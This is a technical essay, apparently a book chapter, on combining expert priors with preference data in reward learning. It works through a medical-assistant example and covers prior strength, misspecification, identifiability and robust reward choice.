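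Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this division of labour in their study of imagined outcomes. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discussed which goals people might have and which of these the available data could measure. The models then wrote a small program to compute each feature and guessed its likely range. To learn the weights, the method drew random values from those ranges and asked for preferences between pairs of the resulting outcomes. It chose pairs on which its current estimates disagreed most, and limited each pair to differences in at most two features to make the outcomes easier to compare.

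The researchers also asked a language model to write the whole reward function directly. Even when given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote no better a function than it did with no description. Learning the weights from preferences came much closer to the true reward. This fits Zou and Liu's finding that language models can identify the relevant features and the direction of their effects but misjudge the size of those effects. Physicians may have similar strengths and weaknesses, though neither study tested that.

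Imagined outcomes could also help when the shorter answers in the collected data are always less complete. The developers could describe an answer that is both short and complete before the assistant is able to write one, and ask patients whether they would prefer it. But patients might judge a description differently from a real answer, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got their labels from a script or a language model rather than from people.

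The approach carries over to language models if the features are written criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from 329 criteria, many of which rarely or never come up in its experiments, and fits weights to rankings of candidate answers. The model being trained both scored the answers on the criteria and ranked them, so the fitted weights describe that model's preferences. To get the patients' weights, developers would need patients to rank the answers.

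Leaving brevity off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero with infinite precision, even if the experts were only mildly sure that it didn't matter. The formula's shape is fixed too. A sum of features can't express that a wrong dose makes an answer worthless, because a complete and brief answer with the wrong dose still gets points for completeness and brevity. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* criticises linear rewards built on hand-coded features as too limited, and replaces them with a flexible function learned from the comparisons.

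A less restrictive option is to add the experts' features to a neural network's usual input. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) does this by combining the text of an answer with structured features. This highlights the experts' features without preventing the network from learning others, but the network has more to learn, so the saving in data is likely to be smaller.

### Pairs labelled by experts

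Experts can also express their judgement by comparing answers, as other raters do. Physicians compare an initial set of answers, and the developers train the reward model on those choices before adding patients' choices. The physicians don't have to state a weight, name a feature or write a formula, so this method can capture knowledge they use but can't easily explain. However, their choices also mix their factual beliefs with their values.

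How much the early labels count depends on what the developers do with them later. The most transparent method is to refit the model to all the pairs. Suppose physicians label 100 pairs of answers that differ by one unit of brevity and choose the shorter answer 50 times. Patients then label another 100 such pairs and choose the shorter answer 73 times. The shorter answer wins 123 of the 200 comparisons, which gives a brevity weight of 0.47. If patients label 1,000 pairs instead of 100 and choose the shorter answer at the same rate, the weight rises to 0.89.

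With the physicians' stated range of 46 to 54, the first 100 patient pairs raised the weight only to 0.18. The physicians would have to label about 400 evenly split pairs to have as much influence as that range. An expert can state a narrow range in a few seconds, but labelling that many pairs takes a lot of work. The work also offers some protection against casual overconfidence.

Many developers instead train on one dataset and then continue on the next. For a reward with three weights, the physicians' earlier labels would eventually have no effect if the patients' pairs are enough to determine all three weights, because training on those pairs to completion gives the same result from any starting point. The physicians' influence lasts only if training stops early, so its strength depends on technical settings that nobody chose with the physicians in mind.

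Early training can have a lasting effect on a neural network. On the button task, Cao and colleagues trained a reward model first on demonstrations and then on preference data, and the robot's success rate levelled off at 20%. When they instead used the demonstration-trained reward as a fixed prior and added a correction, the success rate reached 100%. In the first approach, the signal that updates the network had dropped almost to zero when training on preferences began, so the reward model practically stopped learning. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the change of loss function. Physicians' and patients' labels would both use the same loss function, so the failure may not carry over, but developers should check that the model still responds to new labels.

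Some methods deliberately restrict what later labels can change. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a neural reward model on an initial set of labelled pairs and records how its parameters move. It then finds a few directions that summarise this movement, and each later choice updates a normal distribution over positions along them. This makes Bayesian updating practical for a large network. But if physicians who ignored length had labelled the initial pairs, moving along those directions might not change how the reward responds to length, so patients' later choices could have little effect on that response.

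Retraining the network from scratch avoids this. In their repair experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reset the network's parameters in every round and retrained it on all the pairs collected so far. Developers who use expert labels can do the same. If they also record who labelled each pair, they can later remove the physicians' labels and see what changes.

### Comparing the four forms

The developers can combine these forms. For example, the physicians could choose features for a rough reward, and the developers could then fix that reward as r⁰ and learn a correction from patients' choices.

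| Form | What experts supply | What preference data can change | What preference data cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over weights | A best guess and a range for each weight | Any listed weight, more slowly if its range is narrow | The list of features, values with zero prior probability, and weights that the pairs can't separate |
| Fixed reward plus correction | A complete reward function, even a rough one | The score of any answer, including for qualities the experts overlooked | Gaps too large for a bounded correction, and errors about behaviour that nobody compares |
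| Chosen features | A list of measurable properties | The size and sign of every listed weight | Missing features and the shape of the formula |
| Expert-labelled pairs | Choices between outputs | Anything the model can represent, if developers refit it to all pairs and later ones outweigh the experts' | Whatever early training has frozen, if developers continue from it instead of refitting |

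## Setting the strength of the prior

Whichever form of prior the developers choose, somebody has to decide how much the experts' judgement should count relative to the patients' choices. For a distribution over the weights, this means setting a standard deviation, s, for each feature, with a smaller s making the prior stronger. The physicians' s for brevity was 0.1. It came directly from the range they gave, and nobody checked how many comparisons it would take to overrule them.

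### When a prior lowers the error

Suppose the developers want to estimate one weight. An estimate based only on patients' choices is right on average, but it varies from sample to sample with variance v. The experts' best guess misses the true weight by b, and they state a variance of s². If both distributions are normal, the posterior's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = a × (estimate from the data) + (1 − a) × (experts' guess), where a = s² / (s² + v).

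The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. For the data alone it is v. For the weighted average it is

a²v + (1 − a)²b².

The first term is the sampling noise that remains, and the second is the part of the experts' error that remains. The prior lowers the total when (1 − a)²b² is less than (1 − a²)v. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)² and substituting for a gives

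b² < v + 2s².

Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, give an equivalent condition, which they credit to a 1994 study by Samaniego and Reneau. They conclude that a prior makes an estimate worse only if the person who chose it is both "misguided" (the guess is poor) and "stubborn" (the guess is given too much weight).

With only a few pairs, v is large and almost any prior helps. As pairs accumulate, v shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches b² < 2s². A prior therefore helps with any amount of data if its error b is less than about 1.4 times its stated standard deviation s. A prior with a larger error helps at first but does harm once the team has collected enough pairs.

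The physicians' prior for brevity reaches that point almost immediately. When the true weight is 1, n pairs that differ by one unit of brevity give a sampling variance, v, of about 5.1/n. The physicians' error is 1 and their s is 0.1, so their prior helps only while v is above 0.98, or for about the first five pairs, though the normal approximation is rough with so few pairs. After 100 pairs, the mean squared error is about 13 times what it would be without the prior.

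The same wrong guess would have been harmless if the physicians had been less sure of it. With a standard deviation of 0.71 or more, the condition holds for any number of pairs. To give a standard deviation of 0.71, the physicians would have had to say that between 24 and 76 of every 100 patients would choose the shorter answer, instead of between 46 and 54.

Simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) show the same pattern when analysts estimate the effects of experiments they selected for their good results. Pulling every estimate towards a fixed prior mean worked well when the true average was close to that mean, but did more harm the further apart the two were.

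### A test with 99 students

Neath and Langenfeld describe a classroom experiment that shows how often ordinary guesses meet the condition. Samaniego asked 99 students to estimate the proportion of the 758 pages in an edition of *Of Human Bondage* that began with a word of six or more letters. Each gave a best guess and said how much weight a random sample of ten pages should receive relative to it. The true proportion was 30%.

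Weak priors do little damage even when they are wrong. Combining the guess with the sample gave a better estimate than the sample alone for 88 of the 99 students. One of those 88 had guessed 73%, which was badly wrong, but had given the sample 80% of the weight, so the guess counted for only 2.5 pages of data. If the sample had been 100 pages and the guess had still counted for 2.5, including the guess would have raised the mean squared error by only 0.4% compared with using the sample alone.

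The result somewhat overstates the benefit of priors, because ten pages is a tiny sample and easy to improve on. The students' ranges also deserve less trust than their estimates, so a team can be too confident in an estimate even when a prior has made it more accurate. Neath and Langenfeld scored 95% ranges on their width and how far they missed the truth, and 90 students' ranges scored better than the one based on the sample alone. But 14 of those 90 ranges would contain the truth less than 95% of the time, and the worst would contain it only 69% of the time.

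### Correcting for overconfidence

If experts are well calibrated, their squared errors average s², which is below v + 2s², so their priors help on average with any amount of data. About 84% of these priors have errors small enough to keep helping indefinitely as data accumulates.

Priors help much less when experts are overconfident. The aircraft panel's 90% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time, which makes them about 3.5 times too narrow if errors are normal and centred on zero. Squared errors would then average about 12.4s², and only 31% of priors would keep helping no matter how much data the team collected. With a stated s of 0.1, the priors would help on average only for about the first 50 pairs.

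The remedy is to multiply the standard deviation by 3.5, which cuts the precision about twelvefold. Under these assumptions, this is the best single correction because the average error is lowest when s² equals the experts' average squared error. The physicians' s would rise from 0.1 to 0.35, and their range would widen from 46–54 to about 36–64. After 100 pairs, the estimated brevity weight would be 0.72 instead of 0.18. The prior would do far less harm, but still some, because an error of 1 is nearly three of the corrected standard deviations.

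The factor of 3.5 comes from nine people answering 14 questions, so the developers should calculate their own from their panel's answers to the seed questions. They should also check how much the misses vary in size. If most of the panel's ranges are slightly too narrow and a few are far off, a single factor will weaken the good judgements too much and the bad ones too little.

The assumption that errors centre on zero matters even more. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) considers a researcher who combines one unbiased experiment with several studies that may be biased. Assuming that the biases average zero lets those studies improve the estimate, but the paper argues there is usually no reason to assume this. If the researcher instead estimates the average bias from the same data, the reported uncertainty still falls, even though the result is no more accurate than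 the experiment alone.

Physicians could easily share a bias of this kind, for example by consistently underestimating how much patients care about ease of reading. Widening their ranges would not remove the bias, but seed questions can reveal it. Suppose the physicians' implied weights on such questions are too low by 0.3 on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst who only widens the prior needs an s of 0.36, which makes the prior worth about 31 pairs of patients' choices. If the analyst first raises the best guess by 0.3, an s of 0.2 is enough, and the prior is worth about 100 pairs. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) accepts a similar adjustment for drug trials if there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias.

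It is worth keeping the experts' original ranges on record and applying any discount separately, so that readers can see both what the physicians believed and how far the developers trusted them. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) does this with a confidence parameter that changes how much a prior counts without changing the prior itself.

Some statements may be too noisy to use. In *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, Pitcan (2026) studies experts who give example values of a quantity and rate how plausible each one is. Pitcan proves that using the ratings gives a more accurate prior than using the examples alone if the noise in the ratings is below a certain limit, and compares that limit with eleven datasets of people's judgements about frequencies.

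### How many comparisons a prior is worth

Most people find a prior's strength easier to understand as "worth 400 comparisons" than as a standard deviation of 0.1. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* explains that, for a common family of models, updating a prior gives the same result as adding a certain number of imaginary observations to the real ones. That number, called the effective sample size, measures the prior's strength.

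For a Bradley-Terry weight, the match is approximate. Near a weight of zero, each pair that differs by one unit of the feature adds about 0.25 to the precision, so a prior with precision 1/s² is worth about 4/s² pairs. The developers can also calculate how many pairs it would take to correct a wrong prior. If the prior centres on zero and the true weight is w, the expected number needed to move the estimate halfway is

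n = (w/2) / (s² × [σ(w) − σ(w/2)]).

If the true weight is 1 and the prior is normal, centred on zero with standard deviation s, moving the estimate halfway to the truth takes about 4.6/s² pairs that differ by one unit in the feature. Moving it nine-tenths of the way takes almost ten times as many, because the gap between predicted and actual choices shrinks as the estimate approaches the truth.

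| Stated standard deviation | Pairs the prior is worth | Pairs to reach a weight of 0.5 | Pairs to reach 0.9 | Pairs to reach 0.5 if one in twenty varies in brevity | Error after 100 one-unit pairs, compared with no prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 460 | 4,500 | 9,200 | 13 times |
| 0.35 | 33 | 38 | 370 | 750 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 180 | 370 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 45 | 90 | 0.9 times |

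(The error column compares mean squared errors.)

These figures are consistent with *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), which warns that the influence of a wrong prior may take far more observations to fade, even if the rest of the model is correct.

The column for one pair in twenty is probably the most realistic, because pairs from ordinary conversations differ in many ways and few isolate brevity. If only one in twenty does, and the rest provide no information about it, the developers would need about 9,200 pairs to get halfway to the true weight, which would cost about $12,000 at $1.30 each. Choosing pairs deliberately is much cheaper. With pairs that differ by two units of brevity, the developers would need about 170 instead of the 460.

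The number of collected pairs a prior is worth therefore varies by feature. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) makes a related point about models of the dependence among many variables. An expert might intend a prior to count as much as a study of a certain size, but its actual worth can differ because the parameters are linked and the prior carries more information about some than others. So the developers should calculate how many pairs the prior is worth for each weight, using the kinds of pairs they expect to collect.

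### Working back from the budget

Developers can also calculate how strong a prior they can safely use from the number of pairs they can collect. Suppose they can collect 100 pairs that differ by one unit of brevity. To correct nine-tenths of an error of 1, they need an s of at least 0.67, so the prior can be worth only about nine pairs. To correct half of the error, they need an s of at least 0.21, so the prior can be worth about 87 pairs.

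A prior weak enough for a little data to correct large errors gives up most of the data saving that led the team to consult experts. If the physicians had been right that the weight was zero, 100 pairs without a prior would have given an estimate with a typical error of 0.2. Their original prior would have reduced that error to 0.04, while a prior with an s of 0.67 would have reduced it only to 0.18.

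The FDA's draft guidance helps with this choice by separating two kinds of prior. The final calculation uses the analysis prior. Design priors describe what the truth might be, and sponsors use them before the trial to simulate its results. The FDA asks sponsors to try pessimistic assumptions, including a drug that has no effect, and to justify how far the results will rely on the prior. It also warns that results are more sensitive to the prior when the sample is small.

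The medical assistant's developers could have run the same kind of simulation before collecting any choices. They would have kept the physicians' prior for the analysis, set the true brevity weight to −1, 0 and 1 in turn, simulated choices for the planned number of pairs, and measured how far each estimate was from the true weight. The simulation takes minutes on a laptop and would have shown that 100 pairs could not overturn the physicians' opinion if it was wrong.

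### Limiting the influence of expert-labelled pairs

When experts supply labelled pairs instead of ranges, their influence grows with every pair they label. If physicians label 10,000 pairs and the developers refit the model to all the data, the physicians' choices count for as much as 10,000 choices by patients. But if the physicians share a false belief about patients, their last 9,000 labels mostly repeat that belief.

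*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to limit this. Its model assumes that a rater chooses according to their own version of the reward, whose weights are normally distributed around the true weights with standard deviation 1/λ. A larger λ therefore means a more knowledgeable rater. A second number, β, measures how consistently the rater chooses the option that their own weights favour.

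Labels then provide direct evidence only about the rater's weights, so more labels from physicians measure their opinion more precisely without making it more reliable. Suppose λ is 2, β is 1, and the physicians' brevity weight is near zero. After they label N one-unit pairs, the variance of the resulting prior is about 1/λ² + 4/N. With 100 pairs, the variance is 0.29 and the prior is worth 14 patient pairs. With 10,000, the variance is 0.25 and the prior is worth 16.

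Agnihotri and colleagues tested their method in two small simulated environments, measuring regret, the gap in reward between the learned policy and the best possible one. Regret fell as raters became more knowledgeable or more consistent, and as they supplied more labels. However, developers have to estimate λ and β, though they could use seed questions for λ. If physicians' implied weights are typically off by 0.35, λ is about 2.9. The model also assumes that a rater's errors centre on the truth, so a bias that raters share causes the same problem as it does with a widened prior.

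Assuming too much expertise can greatly increase regret. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) compared two ways of learning from people demonstrating a task. One assumed a fixed level of skill, and the other estimated skill along with the reward. When the fixed assumption was wrong, regret was about 100 times as large as when skill was estimated.

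### Firm on some features, loose on others

A panel can deserve a lot of trust on one weight and very little on another, so applying the same discount to every feature would waste useful knowledge.

The robot experiments by Merker and colleagues give the most direct evidence for setting the prior's strength feature by feature. Their prior was strong on well-taught features and flat on neglected ones. In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distracting objects. The researchers made a simulated demonstrator neglect one or two of the relevant features, in 20 combinations.

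The gains of 13.0% after five choices and 11.3% after ten were averages over all 20. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four choices, in a case where the demonstrator had ignored both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A simpler prior that only pulled the distracting objects' weights towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full version, so much of the benefit came from discarding bad estimates for the neglected features, as the condition b² < v + 2s² would imply when an error is large and the stated uncertainty is small.

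The difference also appeared when a physical robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations did not account for the distance to a cat, the standard method's best movements after ten choices still brought the knife much closer to the cat than the new method's did.

In the 12-person study, each participant answered ten comparisons per task, starting from simulated demonstrations that neglected the distance to either a laptop or a person. The researchers tested the prior with and without a sentence telling participants which feature to focus on. The prior and the sentence each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and together they improved it most. The sentence also made the comparisons feel like less work.

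In simulations with one neglected feature, however, the benefit of such instructions peaked early and then declined, because people who judge only one feature reveal nothing about how it trades off against the others. Asking patients to "focus on length" would quickly show whether they prefer short answers, but not how much information they would give up for a shorter one.

Keeping a bad estimate can waste far more preference data than discarding a good one. Developers who wrongly flatten a good prior with an s of 0.35 lose the 33 pairs it was worth, but if they wrongly keep an s of 0.1 on a weight that is off by 1, they need about 4,500 one-unit pairs to correct nine-tenths of the error. When they are unsure about a feature, they will usually need less data if they loosen the prior.

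The rule for irrelevant features doesn't follow this advice closely enough. Merker and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature mattered. If most of the answers were no, they set the feature's precision to the share of no answers times the typical precision of the well-taught features, so six no answers out of ten gave 60% of that typical precision. If that typical precision were 100, the same as the physicians', a feature with six no answers would have a prior standard deviation of 0.13, and it would take about 280 one-unit pairs to move its weight halfway to a true value of 1. That is a lot of confidence to draw from a nearly even split, especially since Zou and Liu found that a model's repeated answers tend to share the same errors. A mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution would represent the doubt better.

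Setting the prior's strength is harder with neural reward models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses a normal prior that is equally wide in every direction the model can learn, and none of those directions corresponds to brevity or correctness.

### Values inherited from a base model

A reward model for a language model has leanings before any expert contributes, because developers usually build it from an existing language model, called the base model, and then train it on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the base model's leanings survive this training.

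One study compared how ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across 54 versions of the question, when it asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words, even before their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

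The ten models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using the same preference pairs and settings for Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (two billion). On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and never closed.

They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. At $1.30 a pair, 100,000 human comparisons would cost $130,000.

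Even that much data did not always remove the base model's leanings. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured relationship words even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap with Llama's remained after training on 106,000 preference pairs. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. The amount of data isn't the only possible explanation, because that group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

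The figure of 100,000 isn't the effective sample size of a base model, because the preference pairs were general-purpose and probably few of them had much to do with achievement or relationships. As with brevity, far fewer pairs might correct the disputed values if they were collected for that purpose. The study also measured how far the reward models were from each other, not from what people want, so two models could agree and both be wrong. It tested mostly one-word answers, and scores on those may not predict how the models score a page of medical advice.

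Like an expert prior, a base model's leanings shape the reward before the preference data arrives and can persist after training on it. But an expert prior has a stated best guess and range, so the developers can score it against seed questions, widen the range by a factor of 3.5 or remove the prior. The base model's leanings come from the text it learned from, nobody stated them, and no single setting controls their strength. How long they last depends on the amount and content of the preference data, the training method and the base model itself.

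The medical assistant could therefore have two priors on brevity. If its developers fix the physicians' reward and train a language model to supply the correction, the correction starts with any preference the base model already has for long or short answers. Widening the physicians' range would not change that preference. The developers could at least measure it by training the correction on two different base models with the same patients' choices, then comparing how the two corrections score pairs of answers that differ only in length.

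## Errors that more preference data cannot correct

The physicians' narrow range for brevity slows learning but doesn't stop it. If the developers kept collecting pairs that differ in length, the estimated weight would eventually reach 1. Statisticians call this property consistency. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, define it for a posterior as follows. For every distance ε > 0,

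Πₙ(P : d(P, P₀) > ε | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 0 as n grows.

Here P₀ is the true distribution of the observations X₁ to Xₙ, d measures how far apart two distributions are, and Πₙ is the posterior after n observations. However small a margin of error the developers choose, the posterior probability outside it approaches zero as n grows.

Enough preference data will outweigh a mistaken prior if the prior gives the true value some probability, because the prior counts only once while every new pair adds evidence. Suppose the physicians consider only two brevity weights, 0 and 1, and give odds of a million to one in favour of 0. If the true weight is 1, each pair whose responses differ by one unit of brevity typically multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by about 1.12, so about 125 such pairs bring the odds to even. If the physicians had given the weight of 1 no probability at all, its odds would stay at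 zero however many pairs were added.

Several conditions must hold for more preference data to correct an error. The prior and the model must allow for the true reward, and the choices must be able to distinguish it from other rewards. The developers must keep comparing answers that differ on the disputed feature. The people choosing must express the preferences that the developers want to learn. If any of these conditions fails, the error can remain no matter how much data of the same kind the developers collect, and they may even become more certain of it.

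### Rewards that the prior or the model excludes

If the true distribution lies outside everything the prior allows, the posterior settles on the closest distribution that it does allow. Kleijn and van der Vaart measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = E[ln(p₀(X) / p(X))],

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the truth and the candidate give to an observation, and E averages over observations from the true distribution. (The calibration score for experts uses the same measure.) If P* is the allowed distribution with the smallest divergence, then

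Πₙ(P : d(P, P*) ≥ Mεₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 0,

where M is a constant and εₙ is a margin that shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near P*, and the set of allowed distributions must not be too complex. For a reward model, P* corresponds to the allowed reward with the lowest average Bradley-Terry loss on unlimited data.

Suppose the developers had turned the physicians' opinion into a prior that allows only brevity weights between −0.2 and 0.2, two standard deviations either side of zero. If the true weight were 1, the posterior would move to the upper end of this range and stay there. After 1,000 one-unit pairs, it would have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of less than 0.01, indicating almost no uncertainty about the weight. The model would predict that 55% of patients choose the shorter answer, although 73% actually do.

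Leaving out a feature can also distort the weights of the remaining features. Suppose patients' true weights are 1.5 for completeness and 1 for brevity, but the formula has no brevity term. In half of the collected pairs, one answer is a unit more complete and a unit longer, and 62% of patients choose it. In the other half, one answer is a unit more complete but no longer, and 82% choose it. The model must give the same prediction for both kinds of pair, so the fitted prediction is 72%, which corresponds to a completeness weight of 0.94. The weight would be 0.5 with only the first kind of pair and 1.5 with only the second. The mix of pairs therefore changes the weight the model converges to, whereas if the model contained the true reward, the mix would only affect how fast it converged.

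In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) saw a severe version of this in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. When the reward model had no information about the food on the spoon, the trained robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97% of the time. Without it, the reward model put too much weight on the features it had, including a joint angle irrelevant to the true reward.

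A model can also be wrong about how people choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some mistakes about the available options cancelled out on average. The most harmful kind led the robot towards the opposite of the true reward, because the robot treated the best option the person had as the worst they could have chosen.

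The medical assistant's developers could make this mistake if they learned from answers that physicians had written. If a hospital template requires every answer to list all side effects, the physicians could not write short ones. Developers who don't know about the template would conclude that the physicians had considered short answers and rejected them. Comparisons avoid this particular problem because the developers know which two answers each person saw.

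Some error in the model of choice is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. The practical issue is whether a small error in that model causes a small or large error in the reward.

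More labels of the same kind can't recover a reward that the model's formula excludes. The bounded correction described earlier has the same limitation, as does a written rubric that omits a criterion. To discover a missing feature, developers need richer data, such as patients' reasons in their own words, but they may not need new choices. If they kept the full text of every answer, they can count the words, add brevity to the formula and refit it to the old pairs, which they can't do if they kept only scores for correctness and completeness.

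### Rewards that fit the data equally well

Even a model that contains the true reward may not be able to single it out. Skalse and colleagues turn the earlier point, that this is harmless when all the rewards that fit lead to the same behaviour, into a formal condition. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result that the developers want from it, such as the best policy. The condition is that, for any two rewards,

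f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

How much remains ambiguous depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare every possible stretch of behaviour, down to single steps, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. If people compare only complete episodes, the data cannot reveal certain bonuses that the reward function adds at one step and subtracts later. These bonuses don't change which policy is best, so developers who only want a good policy in that environment can ignore them.

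Perfectly consistent choices can reveal less than inconsistent ones. If 73% of patients prefer one answer to another, developers learn how much better it is, whereas they would learn only the ranking if every patient always picked the better answer. From a ranking alone, developers can't tell whether a sure, moderately good outcome is better than a gamble between a very good one and a bad one, so the ranking may not determine the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

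The positive results assume that people compare every possible pair, over and over. The medical assistant's developers have only the pairs they collected. Suppose again that in all of them the more complete answer is also longer by the same number of units. It is easier here to give length a weight of its own, which is the brevity weight with its sign reversed. If two answers differ by d units on both features, the difference in reward is

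d × (w_completeness + w_length).

The choices therefore depend only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose the physicians' best guesses are 1 for completeness and 0 for length, with equal variances, and unlimited data show that the sum is 0.5. The most probable weights are those that minimise

(w_completeness − 1)² + (w_length − 0)², subject to w_completeness + w_length = 0.5.

The prior weights sum to 1, so their sum has to fall by 0.5. Because the variances are equal, each weight takes half of the change, which gives 0.75 for completeness and −0.25 for length. The difference between the weights stays at 1 however many of these comparisons we collect, because no choice between these pairs depends on it. The standard deviation of each weight falls by 29% and no further.

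If the true weights are 1.5 and −1, their sum is also 0.5, so the model predicts every choice in the collection correctly. Yet unlimited data have moved the completeness weight from 1 to 0.75, further from its true value. Suppose the assistant learns to pad its answers, so that a new answer is one unit more complete but two units longer than the original. Its true reward is 0.5 lower, and only 38% of patients would choose it. But the fitted model scores it 0.25 higher, so training encourages padding.

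Greater confidence about length makes the completeness estimate worse. When the variances differ, each weight changes in proportion to its variance. If the physicians' standard deviation is 0.5 for completeness and 0.1 for length, the fitted weights are 0.52 and −0.02. The length weight stays close to the physicians' mistaken guess, and almost all of the correction goes to the completeness weight.

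Testing on held-out pairs won't reveal this if they come from the same collection. Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preferences each. The models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out preferences correctly, but the policies trained on them often failed:

| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
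| Feeding a patient | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot had access to all the relevant features this time. However, most of its training examples approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon forward also brought it closer. The reward model learned to value forward movement, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Training on 52,326 preferences did not prevent this error, and more examples from the front would have had the same gap. When Tien and colleagues compared datasets, they also found that accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour, since some models with 99.5% validation accuracy behaved worse than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

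A few pairs that break the pattern can reduce the error more than any number of pairs that follow it. The medical assistant's developers could rewrite answers to be shorter but just as complete, and ask patients to compare the versions. If both priors had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the old pairs had already fixed the sum of the two weights, about 40 such pairs, each differing by one unit of length, would move the length weight halfway to its true value. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each resolves ambiguities that the other leaves. They add that most sources in a single environment share similar ambiguities, so collecting data in several environments may help more than collecting several types of feedback in one.

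An ambiguity in the learned reward that was harmless in one environment can also matter in a new one. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward can fit unlimited demonstrations perfectly and still assign arbitrary values to actions whose consequences differ in the new environment. Developers who plan to use a learned reward in a new environment therefore need data from that environment.

### Choosing safely among the rewards that remain

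Sometimes the developers can't get the pairs they need. Most methods then pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering all of them, which they call the feasible set, and choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest:

x* = argmin over x of [max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)].

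Here x is the decision, such as a policy or an estimate, and L(r, x) is the loss from that decision if r is the true reward. The worst-case loss at x* measures how inadequate the data are for the purpose, whereas Skalse and colleagues' condition shows only whether the ambiguity could matter.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the idea on a small problem with three unknown reward values. The task was to estimate how strongly a simulated person preferred one policy to another. The rewards that fit the six pieces of feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

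The same calculation works for the medical assistant. Suppose the developers know that the completeness and length weights add up to 0.5, and the physicians are sure that the completeness weight is between 0 and 2. Making an answer one unit shorter could then change its reward by anything from −0.5 to 1.5. The robust estimate of this change is 0.5, with a worst-case error of 1. Because the range includes both losses and gains, the developers can see that they don't know whether shorter answers are better. They could easily have missed this with the earlier Bayesian estimate of 0.25.

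This method needs no probability distribution over rewards, but it still depends on the limits the experts set. If the physicians had capped the completeness weight at 1.2, the feasible set would have excluded the true value of 1.5 and the worst-case guarantee would have failed. The published algorithm also handles only problems where the goal is to judge how much better one policy is than another.

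### Pairs that the selection rule avoids

A learner that picks the comparisons expected to reduce its uncertainty the most will, as noted earlier, neglect features with narrow priors. The usual measure of that reduction is the expected information gain. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, give the formula for a linear model with normally distributed noise, which simplifies to

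gain = ½ ln(1 + φᵀSφ / σ²).

For a comparison, φ lists the differences between the two answers' features. S is the covariance matrix of the current beliefs about the weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula treats the stated uncertainty as correct, so it gives a low value to questions about a feature whose weight is wrong but stated with high confidence.

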